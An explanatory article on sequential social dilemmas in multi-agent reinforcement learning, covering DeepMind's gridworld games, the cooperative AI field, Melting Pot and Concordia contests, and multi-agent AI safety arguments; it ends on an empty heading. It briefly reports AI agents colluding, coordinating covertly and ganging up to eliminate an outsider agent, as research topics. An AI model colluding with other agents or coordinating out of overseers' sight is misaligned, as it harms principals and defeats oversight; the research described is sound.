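# Sequential social dilemmas in cooperative AI research and AI safety arguments

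## What is a sequential social dilemma, and what did the first experiments show?

A sequential social dilemma is a simulated game in which several learning agents could all do well by cooperating, but each has a reason to act selfishly, either to gain at the others' expense or to avoid losing out to them. Game theorists call acting selfishly "defecting". The dilemma is sequential because cooperating and defecting are patterns of behaviour over many steps, rather than single moves, and agents have to learn them.

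*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "sequential social dilemma". The researchers worked at DeepMind, Google's AI company in London. Their games look like very simple video games, with coloured squares that move about a grid collecting apples or chasing prey. They wanted to model how self-interested parties come to cooperate or fail to, which is an old problem in the social sciences. The games became a reference point for research on cooperation between AI systems only from about 2020.

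### Greed and fear in a two-player game

The older model is the matrix game. Two players each choose once, at the same time, to cooperate or defect, and a small table gives the payoffs. If both cooperate, each gets R (the reward). If both defect, each gets P (the punishment). If one defects against a cooperator, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

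1. R > P. Cooperating together beats defecting together.
2. R > S. Cooperating together beats cooperating alone.
3. 2R > T + S. Steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma in the 2017 paper has R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4. It meets the first three conditions (3 > 1, 3 > 0 and 6 > 4). The fourth requires either greed or fear, and this game has both. Greed means T > R, so a player facing a cooperator gets 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. Fear means P > S, so a player facing a defector gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, and two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

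Two other classic games contain only one of these motives.

| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |

The difference matters for any remedy, because being confident that the other player will cooperate removes the reason to defect in a Stag Hunt but makes defecting attractive in Chicken.

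### From single moves to whole policies

Leibo and colleagues pointed out that matrix games leave out several features of real dilemmas. Real dilemmas unfold over time, cooperation comes in degrees, each side can partly see what the other is starting to do, and nobody has full information. An agent must also learn how to carry out its choice, and one choice may be harder to learn than the other.

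They therefore moved the dilemma into a Markov game, a model in which several agents act step by step and their joint actions determine both the next state of the world and each agent's reward. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The agent's long-term payoff is the sum of its rewards, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is the discount factor. The experiments used a default γ of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

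Formally, a sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game, a set of policies that count as cooperation, and a separate set that count as defection. Given one policy from each set, R is each player's long-term payoff when both use the cooperative policy, and P is the payoff when both use the defecting one. When one player cooperates and the other defects, S is the cooperator's payoff and T is the defector's. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these four payoffs satisfy the conditions above from some starting states.

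The definition classifies policies by some measured behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks. Policies below one threshold are cooperators, policies above another are defectors, and those in between are neither. In practice, the researchers trained some agents in conditions that encouraged peaceful behaviour and others in conditions that encouraged aggression, then took the two sets of policies from the extremes. They played the policies against one another repeatedly in every pairing and averaged the rewards. This produced an empirical payoff matrix, a two-by-two table like the ones above but with measured rather than assumed payoffs.

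In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) built a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Two agents who reach the stag together get 25 each, an agent who reaches it alone loses 1, and a plant is worth 2. In one version, two policies trained to hunt averaged about 10.8 each when they met. A hunter paired with a forager got about 0.5 while the forager got about 1.9, and two foragers got about 1.9 each. The measured matrix is a Stag Hunt because it has fear (foraging beats hunting when the partner forages, 1.9 > 0.5) but no greed (hunting beats foraging when the partner hunts, 10.8 > 1.9). Yasir and colleagues noted that the procedure does not guarantee a valid social dilemma.

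"Dilemma" therefore describes a game together with a choice of policies, not the rules of the game alone. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, tested a game called Externality Mushrooms. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent who eats it, while a green one gives 2 points split among all five players. These immediate rewards set self-interest against the group's interest, but eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so over a long episode even a purely selfish agent does better by eating green. With the policies they trained, total reward was highest when one player defected, so the game failed their test. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, tested their own version with differently trained policies and found that it did show the fear property. The two teams also used somewhat different definitions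 and maps, so the disagreement can't be attributed to the policies alone. Still, a game's design is poor evidence that it is a dilemma for the agents that play it.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

The first two games each had two learning agents. Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each available action will bring. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes took a random one to explore. The networks were tiny by later standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps. Each agent treated the other as part of its surroundings and did not reason about what the other was learning.

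In Gathering, players collect apples worth 1 point each, and a collected apple grows back after a set delay. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition. Leibo and colleagues measured defection by how often players fired, and varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed out.

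After 40 million training steps, the agents mostly left each other alone where apples were plentiful or a hit removed the rival only briefly. They became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or the removal was long. (The paper calls the length of removal the "conflict cost", although a longer removal hurts the victim and benefits the attacker.) Most of the settings that qualified as dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, which involve both greed and fear. The greed arises because an agent that tags a peaceful rival gets time alone with the apples. The fear arises because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets that time, whereas two aggressive agents tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some.

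In Wolfpack, by contrast, cooperating is harder than defecting. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The researchers measured defection by how often a wolf made the capture alone. Increasing either the radius or the bonus for a joint capture produced more cooperation. Sometimes the wolves met first and then hunted together, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other. The measured payoffs matched each of the three classic games under some settings.

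The researchers then changed the agents but kept the games the same. Agents with a higher discount factor, which give more weight to later rewards, defected more in both games. This contrasts with the theory of repeated games, in which patience usually helps to sustain cooperation. In Gathering, the patient agents probably defected more because tagging brings no immediate reward but lets an agent collect apples undisturbed later. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even the patient agents did not learn to attack. Agents with a larger store of past experience to learn from defected less in both games.

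In the best-known result, agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attributed this to which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, collecting apples peacefully requires almost no attention to the other player, while hitting a moving rival with a beam takes skill, so extra capacity goes into aggression. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler and hunting together takes coordination, so extra capacity goes into cooperation. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's summary for general readers, concludes that a greater capacity for complex strategies may yield more cooperation or less, depending on the situation.

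This was also the main argument for using sequential games. Both games can reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a matrix model would treat them as the same, yet the same change to the agents moved behaviour in opposite directions. The explanation fits the rules of both games well, but it rests on a comparison of only two network sizes. The later grid Stag Hunt supports the broader point with a different learning algorithm. Yasir and colleagues made eight versions that differed only in where the agents and the stag started and how the stag moved. In three of the four versions with a randomly moving stag, the agents settled for foraging. Agents did hunt successfully in those three versions if they had first practised in one where plants were worth nothing. The measured payoffs in all three had the Stag Hunt form, so no one could have predicted from the payoffs alone that ordinary training would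 fail.

The 2017 paper limits its model to cooperation that arises "by habit" rather than through conscious deliberation, because Q-learning belongs to a family of algorithms that neuroscientists regard as a candidate theory of how animals form habits. DeepMind was less careful in its summary, where it suggested that the trained agents could be thought of as an approximation to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economics. An agent whose network is too small to learn a profitable joint hunt is not a good approximation to a perfectly rational one.

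### Cleanup, Harvest and inequity aversion

The next study, also at DeepMind, added more players and looked for a way to increase cooperation. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced two five-player games that researchers still use.

Cleanup is a public goods problem in which apples grow in a field only while waste covers less than 40% of a separate body of water. Waste builds up steadily, and each episode starts just past that threshold, so somebody has to leave the field and clean before anyone can eat, and cleaning earns nothing. Harvest is a commons problem in which apples grow back faster the more apples remain nearby. An empty spot regrows an apple with probability 0.05 per step if three or more apples are nearby, and 0.005 if only one is. If none are, the spot stays empty for the rest of the episode.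 In both games a player can fine another, which takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the player who imposes the fine.

A two-by-two table cannot represent a five-player game, so Hughes and colleagues used a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It shows what one player would get by cooperating and by defecting, for each possible number of cooperators among the others. As in the two-player case, a player must get more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when defectors exploit that player's cooperation. Fear means that defecting gives a higher reward than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it does so when many others cooperate.

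To draw the diagrams, the researchers had to force agents to cooperate or defect. They made free riders in Cleanup by taking away some agents' ability to clean, and made cooperators in Harvest by barring some agents from picking where apples were sparse. Other choices are possible and can affect the result. Willis and colleagues found that agents in a version of Harvest did better by defecting however many others defected, while Guo and colleagues found that they did better by defecting only when some others were defecting too. For human players of Cleanup, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) set the line between cooperating and defecting at a contribution level of 76. With that threshold, the human data also met the 2018 definition.

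The proposed cure came from behavioural economics. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had modelled people as disliking unequal outcomes, in either direction. Hughes and colleagues built the same dislike into the reward from which each agent learns:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j,\,0)$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's ordinary reward from the game, $N$ is the number of players, and each $e$ is a running total of a player's rewards in which older rewards count for less and less. The formula compares running totals because two agents rarely eat an apple on the same step, so comparing rewards step by step would mean little. The α term is a penalty for being behind the others, loosely called envy, and the β term is a penalty for being ahead, or guilt.

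The best results came with an envy weight of α = 5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05. Suppose one agent has a running total of 10 and the other four have 2 each. The leader's guilt penalty is 0.05/4 × 32, or 0.4 points per step. An envious agent among the other four loses 5/4 × 8, or 10 points per step.

Ordinary selfish learners failed in both games. In Cleanup, guilt solved the problem. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently and the total reward was high. Envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt helped a little, but one envious agent out of five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined agents that took too many. The group lost a huge share of its reward to these fines.

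Guilt suits Cleanup because a guilty agent soon finds that cleaning reduces its penalty by putting apples in front of the others. Fines in Cleanup do nothing to make cleaning itself more attractive. They suit Harvest, which calls for restraint, because a fine lands at the moment and place of the overpicking. Timing seems to explain much of this. When the researchers delayed the extra penalty, its benefit disappeared, which suggests that it works by giving agents an early signal of harm that would otherwise show up only much later.

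The method has weaknesses, some of which Hughes and colleagues listed. Guilty agents are easy to exploit, so most of the group has to be guilty for cooperation to last. The result also seems to depend on the set-up. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) tested inequity aversion with two players and a related learning algorithm. In Cleanup, seven out of ten runs ended with one agent cleaning and the other free-riding. In Harvest, the agents stripped the map and collected slightly less than selfish ones did. Wei and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they may not have tuned this one well, but the 2018 result clearly does not carry over to every version of the games.

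A more basic limit is that someone must be able to rewrite the agents' rewards. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) groups inequity aversion with other methods that make agents care about rewards besides their own. In the 2018 experiments, the designers controlled all five agents and let each one see everyone's recent rewards. This is not a problem in a simulation meant to explain human cooperation, but it is a strong assumption when agents belong to different owners, who may not want to install a sense of guilt that others can exploit.

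Later work has mostly confirmed that the two games are hard for selfish learners. In Cleanup, Guo and colleagues measured an average return of zero for agents trained only on their own rewards, and about 1,780 for agents that valued another player's reward half as much as their own. But when Willis and colleagues started with agents that had already learned to clean while playing alone, some kept cleaning in a selfish group of seven, at least until the apples appeared. This suggests that selfish agents fail partly because they never learn what cleaning is good for, and not only because of their incentives. Language models still struggle, even though they can read the rules in advance. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in extended versions of both games. Fewer and fewer agents generally did the cleaning, and every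 team exhausted the orchard.

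## How did these games become part of the cooperative AI agenda?

Gathering and Wolfpack began as models for social science. They acquired a second purpose after December 2020, when eight researchers, seven of them at DeepMind, proposed "cooperative AI" as a field. The proposal contained very little about the games. They became linked to the field mostly because several of the people involved turned them into standard tests for AI agents, and a new charity helped run and pay for contests on those tests.

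### A field defined by a problem

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) defined the field as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. This covers agents that cooperate well, tools that help people cooperate (such as machine translation), and AI methods for designing better rules (such as congestion charges). Much of this work already existed, and they noted that Kraus had argued in 1997 for studying mixed-motive problems. They described the new field as a bet that researchers in scattered areas would get further with a shared problem and vocabulary, and with closer ties to economics, biology and political science.

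"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" organised the field around four capabilities and illustrated them with two-player matrix games. The first is understanding. Suppose two researchers are choosing projects. Row is happy with either project as long as Column works on it too, while Column prefers project C whatever Row does. With the paper's payoffs, Row does better by choosing C only if the chance that Column will choose it is above about 52%. Row will therefore choose C if Row knows what Column wants, but otherwise may pick the other project, leaving both worse off.

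Understanding isn't enough in a Stag Hunt, because hunting together and foraging separately are both stable outcomes. Communication helps, since a player who announces "stag" and expects to be believed does best by actually hunting. It is less useful in Chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve and so has a reason to pretend not to hear. Commitment works there, because if one driver can credibly commit to going straight, the other does best by swerving. A conditional commitment even solves the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player can't gain by defecting against someone who will cooperate if and only if that player does.

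Institutions, the fourth capability, are the conventions, norms and formal rules that make the other three easier. They can link one game to later ones so that reputation matters, or change the payoffs by punishing people who break contracts.

### The case against zero-sum games

Dafoe and colleagues wanted the field to shift from zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, to social dilemmas. Many of the most famous results in multi-agent AI were in zero-sum games such as chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Researchers had a good technical reason to study two-player zero-sum games, since the strategy with the best guaranteed result is also an equilibrium strategy, and a linear program can find it efficiently. But the players have no reason to cooperate, so agents trained on these games never face problems of trust or commitment.

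Dafoe and colleagues pointed to a count of simple games to show that pure conflict is a special case. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player usually gives some pair a reason to cooperate, if only against the third. This is a good argument about possible games, but it doesn't establish how often pure conflict occurs in real life. They said only that they believe it is rare there.

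They also used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort multi-agent papers by whether the players' interests were common, mixed or conflicting, and then compared which fields cited each kind. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on conflicting interests. The share was 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research.

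They called the keywords a rough proxy. The figures are also an imperfect measure of interest in conflict, since a machine learning paper may cite work on Go because it uses the same algorithm. Still, the gap is large and supports their modest conclusion that reinforcement learning researchers had left opportunities in mixed-motive settings underexplored.

Sequential social dilemmas appear only in passing in this argument. Dafoe and colleagues cited the 2017 paper as an example of research on cooperation among artificial agents. They also listed sequential social dilemmas among the tasks that agents can solve when they learn their own communication systems, and described gridworld games that extend over time and space as the state of the art for studying how norms emerge among learning agents. But all their worked examples were matrix games, the model that the 2017 paper had criticised for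 how much it leaves out.

The overlap in authorship is a stronger link. Leibo and Graepel worked on the 2017 paper, and both worked with Hughes and McKee on the 2018 study that introduced Cleanup and Harvest. All four were among the eight who wrote *Open Problems*. *Open Problems* also called for training environments in which cooperative skills are crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable and measurable. Cleanup already came close, since agents can eat only if at least one of them cleans, and the total reward measures how well the group is doing.

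### The Cooperative AI Foundation

Funding followed within months, when a May 2021 commentary in *Nature* by Dafoe and five co-authors announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with an initial $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The funder is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* page. The charity funds and promotes work on making advanced AI better at cooperating, in ways that benefit everyone.

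Five of the eight people who wrote *Open Problems* have roles at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which lists Dafoe and Graepel as trustees and Leibo, Hughes and Larson as advisers. The other trustees include Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's main contribution to the games was to help turn them into public contests, though its early money did not go mainly to gridworlds. Its first major grant, described in its *Announcements*, was $500,000 for Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which works on a version of game theory suited to advanced AI agents. The original funder gave the laboratory another $3 million. Later grants include about $214,000 for a Harvard project on AI for humanitarian crisis negotiation, and one for developing ways to measure how good AI systems are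 at coercion.

### Melting Pot

A group of agents can do well in Cleanup simply because they trained together and adapted to each other's habits, in which case their success wouldn't tell us much about how they would treat strangers. Researchers in other parts of machine learning address this problem by testing a system on examples it did not see in training. Leibo and other DeepMind researchers brought this idea to multi-agent games in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), and an expanded version, *Melting Pot 2.0*, followed in 2022.

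Melting Pot separates a game's physical world and rules, which it calls the "substrate", from the other players. A researcher trains a "focal" population on the substrate, and the evaluators then mix its members with a "background" population of bots that they did not encounter in training. In some tests the focal agents are the majority, which shows whether they keep cooperating when unfamiliar bots join. In others they are the minority and have to adapt to how the bots behave. The score is the focal agents' average reward.

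DeepMind's 2021 results for Commons Harvest: Open, a version of Harvest, cover three learning algorithms, each tested in a selfish form and in a "prosocial" form that trained on the group's reward. Each range below spans the three algorithms.

| Agents | Playing with each other | First test with strangers | Second test with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 16.1–16.3 | 16.1–16.2 | 15.9–16.7 |
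| Prosocial | 51.2–65.7 | 16.4–24.5 | 5.5–13.4 |
| Random actions | 30.0 | 10.1 | 2.3 |

Agents acting at random collected nearly twice as much as selfish agents playing together, presumably because random agents are too inefficient to strip the orchard. Prosocial agents playing with each other collected three to four times as much as selfish ones. Most of that advantage disappeared when they played with strangers, and in the second test they did worse than selfish agents. Testing them only with each other would have made it seem that prosocial training had solved the problem.

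### The 2023 contest

The first contest took place at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* page, the charity ran it with colleagues from DeepMind and MIT. The foundation and DeepMind, which had built the games, sponsored the contest. It offered $10,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 in computing credits.

In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) described the contest's design and results. Teams had to submit agents for four games with 7 to 16 players: Cleanup, a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which players have to agree on which crop to plant, and a game about holding territory. The organisers trained the background bots on simple behaviours and combined these with short scripts. One Cleanup bot, for example, cleaned only when other players were cleaning.

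More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part, and 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 scenarios the teams had no access to beforehand. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that the organisers rescaled the scores so that a method scoring above 1 beat the best earlier method and one scoring below 0 did worse than the worst earlier method. Eight teams scored above 1.

The winning entry used hand-written rules instead of learning. Its developers wrote a separate set of rules for each game, and included a standard pathfinding algorithm and a way to tell their own agents apart from the background players. They improved the rules by watching how the agents performed. Trivedi and colleagues thought this approach worked because the rules of the games were fairly intuitive, and that more intricate games might have favoured trained agents.

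A bigger problem was that teams with high scores often left the background players badly off, especially if the teams used hand-written rules. In one recorded case, two focal agents worked together to eliminate the only background agent and then shared its territory. The organisers wanted to measure cooperative intelligence, which they defined as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and partners. But they ranked teams on the focal agents' rewards alone. They had chosen scenarios in which agents could do well while promoting social welfare, but this didn't mean that agents had to promote it to score well.

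The top two teams also owed their rank to a few games and did very poorly in others. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked teams game by game, made the final scenarios more varied and used several measures of social welfare. The contest therefore produced better scores but only weak evidence of better cooperation. It also showed that a reasonable-looking measure of cooperation can easily reward a group for ganging up on outsiders.

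### Concordia and the move to language

The next year's contest used Concordia, a DeepMind software library for simulations that resemble tabletop role-playing games. Agents interacted through language instead of moving around a grid of coloured squares. In Concordia, an agent reads a description of its situation and writes its intended action in ordinary language. A language model acting as the "game master" then decides what happens.

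The Cooperative AI Foundation again organised the contest, this time with colleagues from DeepMind, MIT, UC Berkeley and University College London, according to its *Concordia Contest 2024* page. It again co-sponsored the contest with DeepMind, and Chandler Smith, one of the foundation's research engineers, led the final report.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) described the five settings as structurally similar to sequential social dilemmas and cited the 2017 paper. In one, workers decide each day whether to strike. If enough strike, the boss comes under pressure to raise everyone's wages, but each worker can earn more in the meantime by turning up. In another, contestants on a reality show discuss and then play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. The other three involve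 haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, and negotiating an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders.

The designers used prior knowledge of what counts as cooperation in each setting to decide which strategies were cooperative, whereas the 2017 paper used measured payoffs.

Every entry had to use the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Competitors wrote only the code around it (the scaffolding), which could, for instance, give the agent a memory or make it work through a set of questions before acting. This rule kept the contest fair to teams with little money. It also means the results reflect how well a small model from 2024 can perform with clever scaffolding.

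There were 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents, which the organisers tested on 14 new scenarios. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. No people played the scenarios, so it's hard to say how poor that is. Only five entries did significantly better than the organisers' own simple baseline, the "rational agent", which is a more informative comparison.

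Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Agents scored between 10 and 20 percentage points lower where a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Strength in persuasion was the main thing that set the best agents apart from the baseline. Common failures included getting distracted from the task, making selfish decisions and losing track of goals, and Smith and colleagues often attributed these to the underlying model. (They used a language model to help judge the agents' behaviour, so this part of the analysis is less solid than the scores.)

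The final round, in which the five leading entries and the baseline played one another, is the clearest sign that success did not carry over to new partners. The agent ranked first in the previous round came last, behind the baseline, and the agent ranked fourth won. Small differences in these rankings can be noise, but a fall from first to last of six is discouraging. Several competitors also reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than in the evaluation. Smith and colleagues accepted that the low scores might therefore show that teams had tuned their agents too closely to the practice scenarios (overfitting), rather than a limit on what language models can do.

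### The agenda in 2026

By 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation was paying more attention to the risks of large populations of agents. It chose 14 doctoral fellows for the year from 240 applicants, 35% more than applied for the first group in 2025. According to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, one will study the internal circuits that allow agents to coordinate covertly. Another will build a testbed that includes decoy agents designed to detect collusion.

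In June the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, announced a much larger programme with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and the British government research funder ARIA. Its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers grants of up to $1 million for work on the safety of AI agents that different people and companies have deployed.

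*Open Problems* is still part of this programme, but is no longer central to it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* page lists it among more than a dozen earlier works that current thinking builds on. Schmidt Sciences names three more recent papers as the direct inspirations, including the Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks.

The call still includes the 2020 paper's request for better environments. "Sandboxes and testbeds" is one of its four priorities, alongside the study of agent networks, infrastructure for agents to identify and trust each other, and oversight methods. But its examples are virtual marketplaces, simulated ecosystems and workflows that span several organisations, which are very different from grid games in which agents collect apples.

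## What do the games contribute to arguments about AI safety?

Most AI safety research concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what some person or organisation wants. The case for also studying groups of agents rests on an argument that alignment isn't enough:

1. Different people and organisations will have AI agents acting on their behalf.
2. The interests of these people and organisations (the agents' principals) partly conflict.
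3. Agents that each serve their own principal faithfully can therefore bring about an outcome that is worse for every principal than another they could have reached.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives a low-stakes example. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The assistant would have done its job well, but if everyone's assistant did the same, every restaurant would look full and nobody could rely on getting a table.

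Dafoe and colleagues distinguished "vertical" from "horizontal" coordination problems. Vertical coordination is between a human and the AI that works for them, and the human's wishes take priority. Horizontal coordination is among several principals whose preferences all count. Alignment is a vertical problem. If it succeeds, the human and the AI want the same thing and have nothing to bargain over, but the human may still need to bargain with other people. Dafoe and colleagues thought this was why alignment research gave too little attention to bargaining, trust and commitment.

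### Which part of the argument the games support

The grid games isolate the horizontal problem because their design removes most of the vertical one. In Gathering, the researchers trained each agent on the same reward they used to score it, so there was no gap between what the agent was supposed to pursue and what it learned to pursue. The agents still attacked each other when apples were scarce. This supports the last step of the argument, which depends on harm being possible without malice or malfunction.

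A Prisoner's Dilemma on paper makes the same point, but the experiments also show that agents can reach the bad outcome by trial and error, even when no action is labelled "defect". A modest change in the environment, such as in how quickly apples grow back, can determine whether this happens.

The games can't support the first two steps, which are claims about how people will use AI agents and what those people want. They also can't show how often faithful agents will end up in harmful conflicts, because researchers designed the games to contain dilemmas. Some of the failures illustrate the argument poorly. Selfish agents in Cleanup sometimes fail because they never learn what cleaning achieves, whereas the argument is about agents that are good at their jobs.

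Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, came closer to a direct test. They gave current language models 77 scenarios in which several users compete for something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. In some runs one agent served all the users, and in others each user had their own agent. On the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent achieved 64%.

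Conflicting interests explain only part of this gap. In teams of sixteen Claude Sonnet 5 agents, only 10% ever did anything. Adding a team lead told to rank jobs by value let teams of four and eight beat the single agent. The score is also a total, so a lower score doesn't mean that every user lost out. The experiment is good evidence that giving everyone their own agent can make a group less effective, but weaker evidence that selfish incentives are the reason.

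### Wouldn't an aligned agent ask first?

An obvious reply to the argument is that an agent that really cares what its principal wants should check before it starts a costly fight, so the principal can say no. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) considered this reply in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks). They focused on conflict that the principals would not endorse on reflection. For aligned agents to end up in such a conflict, an agent must lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what its principal wants from the negotiation, and consulting the principal must also fail to prevent the conflict.

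They thought both could sometimes happen. But if the principals endorse the conflict, the problem lies in their motives, and technical work on the agents won't help much.

Asking the principal would help more in some dilemmas than in others. In a Stag Hunt, a conversation between the principals may be enough. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the principal will tell the agent to defect unless a contract or something similar binds both sides. The claim that alignment isn't enough is therefore more convincing for dilemmas that involve greed than for those that involve only fear.

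Clifton and colleagues also considered whether this research could wait, since aligned AI assistants might later do it much faster. They agreed this was a good reason to put off some questions. They were less willing to put off work on stopping AI systems from making bad commitments early, because it might be too late to undo those commitments by the time better assistants arrived.

### The games as test environments

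The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems, used the games before the founding paper of cooperative AI was published. Its research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), is about catastrophic failures of cooperation involving AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Clifton argued that many such failures amount to mutual defection in a social dilemma, and used the same four payoff conditions as the 2017 paper. An arms race is a standard example, since both sides would be better off if both disarmed, but neither wants to disarm alone.

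The agenda proposes sequential social dilemmas as environments for testing remedies with existing tools. In the scheme Clifton sketched, two agents or their overseers first agree on a measure of joint welfare and work out the pair of policies that maximises it. Each agent then watches for signs that the other has departed from the agreement, such as lower rewards than it should be getting. If it finds any, it switches to a policy that punishes the other agent.

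The harshest punishment for cheating is to minimise the other agent's payoff from then on. In theory this sustains cooperation if each agent can see everything the other does, but it is dangerous if an agent can mistake bad luck for cheating. Researchers could use a game like Gathering to measure how quickly cooperation breaks down as agents see less of what the others do.

Clifton also recognised that simple dilemmas leave out much of what causes real conflict. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each of them. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and each side would lose *c* by fighting. The expected payoffs from war are *pd* − *c* for the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* for the second. If both trust a simulation that gives the first country the same chance of winning, they can award the territory to the simulated winner and each avoid losing *c*. With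 *d* = 100, *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 20, the expected payoffs are 40 and 20 from war, and 60 and 40 from the simulation.

So even a prize that the two sides can't divide gives them no good reason to fight. Clifton concluded that rational parties more plausibly go to war because they can't commit to a settlement, or because they have private information and a reason to lie about it. The original two games are poor tests of either explanation. Agents in Gathering, for example, can't sign an agreement or bluff about their strength, although researchers could add these options.

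### Does conflict get worse as AI improves?

Hammond and colleagues use the dilemmas differently, as part of a classification of what can go wrong between AI agents. One category is miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together. In one of their experiments, two language models had been trained on different national rules for making way for emergency vehicles, one moving right and the other left. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Another category is collusion, which is cooperation that people don't want, such as price-fixing.

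The report classifies social dilemmas as a form of conflict, along with military escalation and extortion. It defines conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could be better for some party without making the others worse off. This definition is much broader than the everyday meaning and includes overfishing a lake as well as war.

The report suggests that miscoordination will tend to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other, while conflict and collusion may get worse. The reasoning is that in a conflict the agents' objectives work against the good outcome. More capable agents may also find ways around the technical, legal and social barriers that normally restrain selfish behaviour.

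The two original games give this suggestion mixed support, because agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Wolfpack can't be set aside as a coordination problem, where Hammond and colleagues expected improvement, because they reserved "miscoordination" for agents with essentially the same objective, and each wolf seeks its own reward. The effect of network size seems to depend on whether cooperating or defecting takes more skill, which is a different distinction from the one between conflict and miscoordination. The evidence is thin, and network size is a crude measure of general capability. The results still count against a general rule that smarter agents fight more, but Hammond and colleagues only said that they might.

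Clifton made a related claim that losses from conflict may grow massively as the parties become more capable. This could be true even if conflicts became rarer. The games can't test this claim because an apple in Gathering is worth one point however capable the agent is.

### Critch's objection

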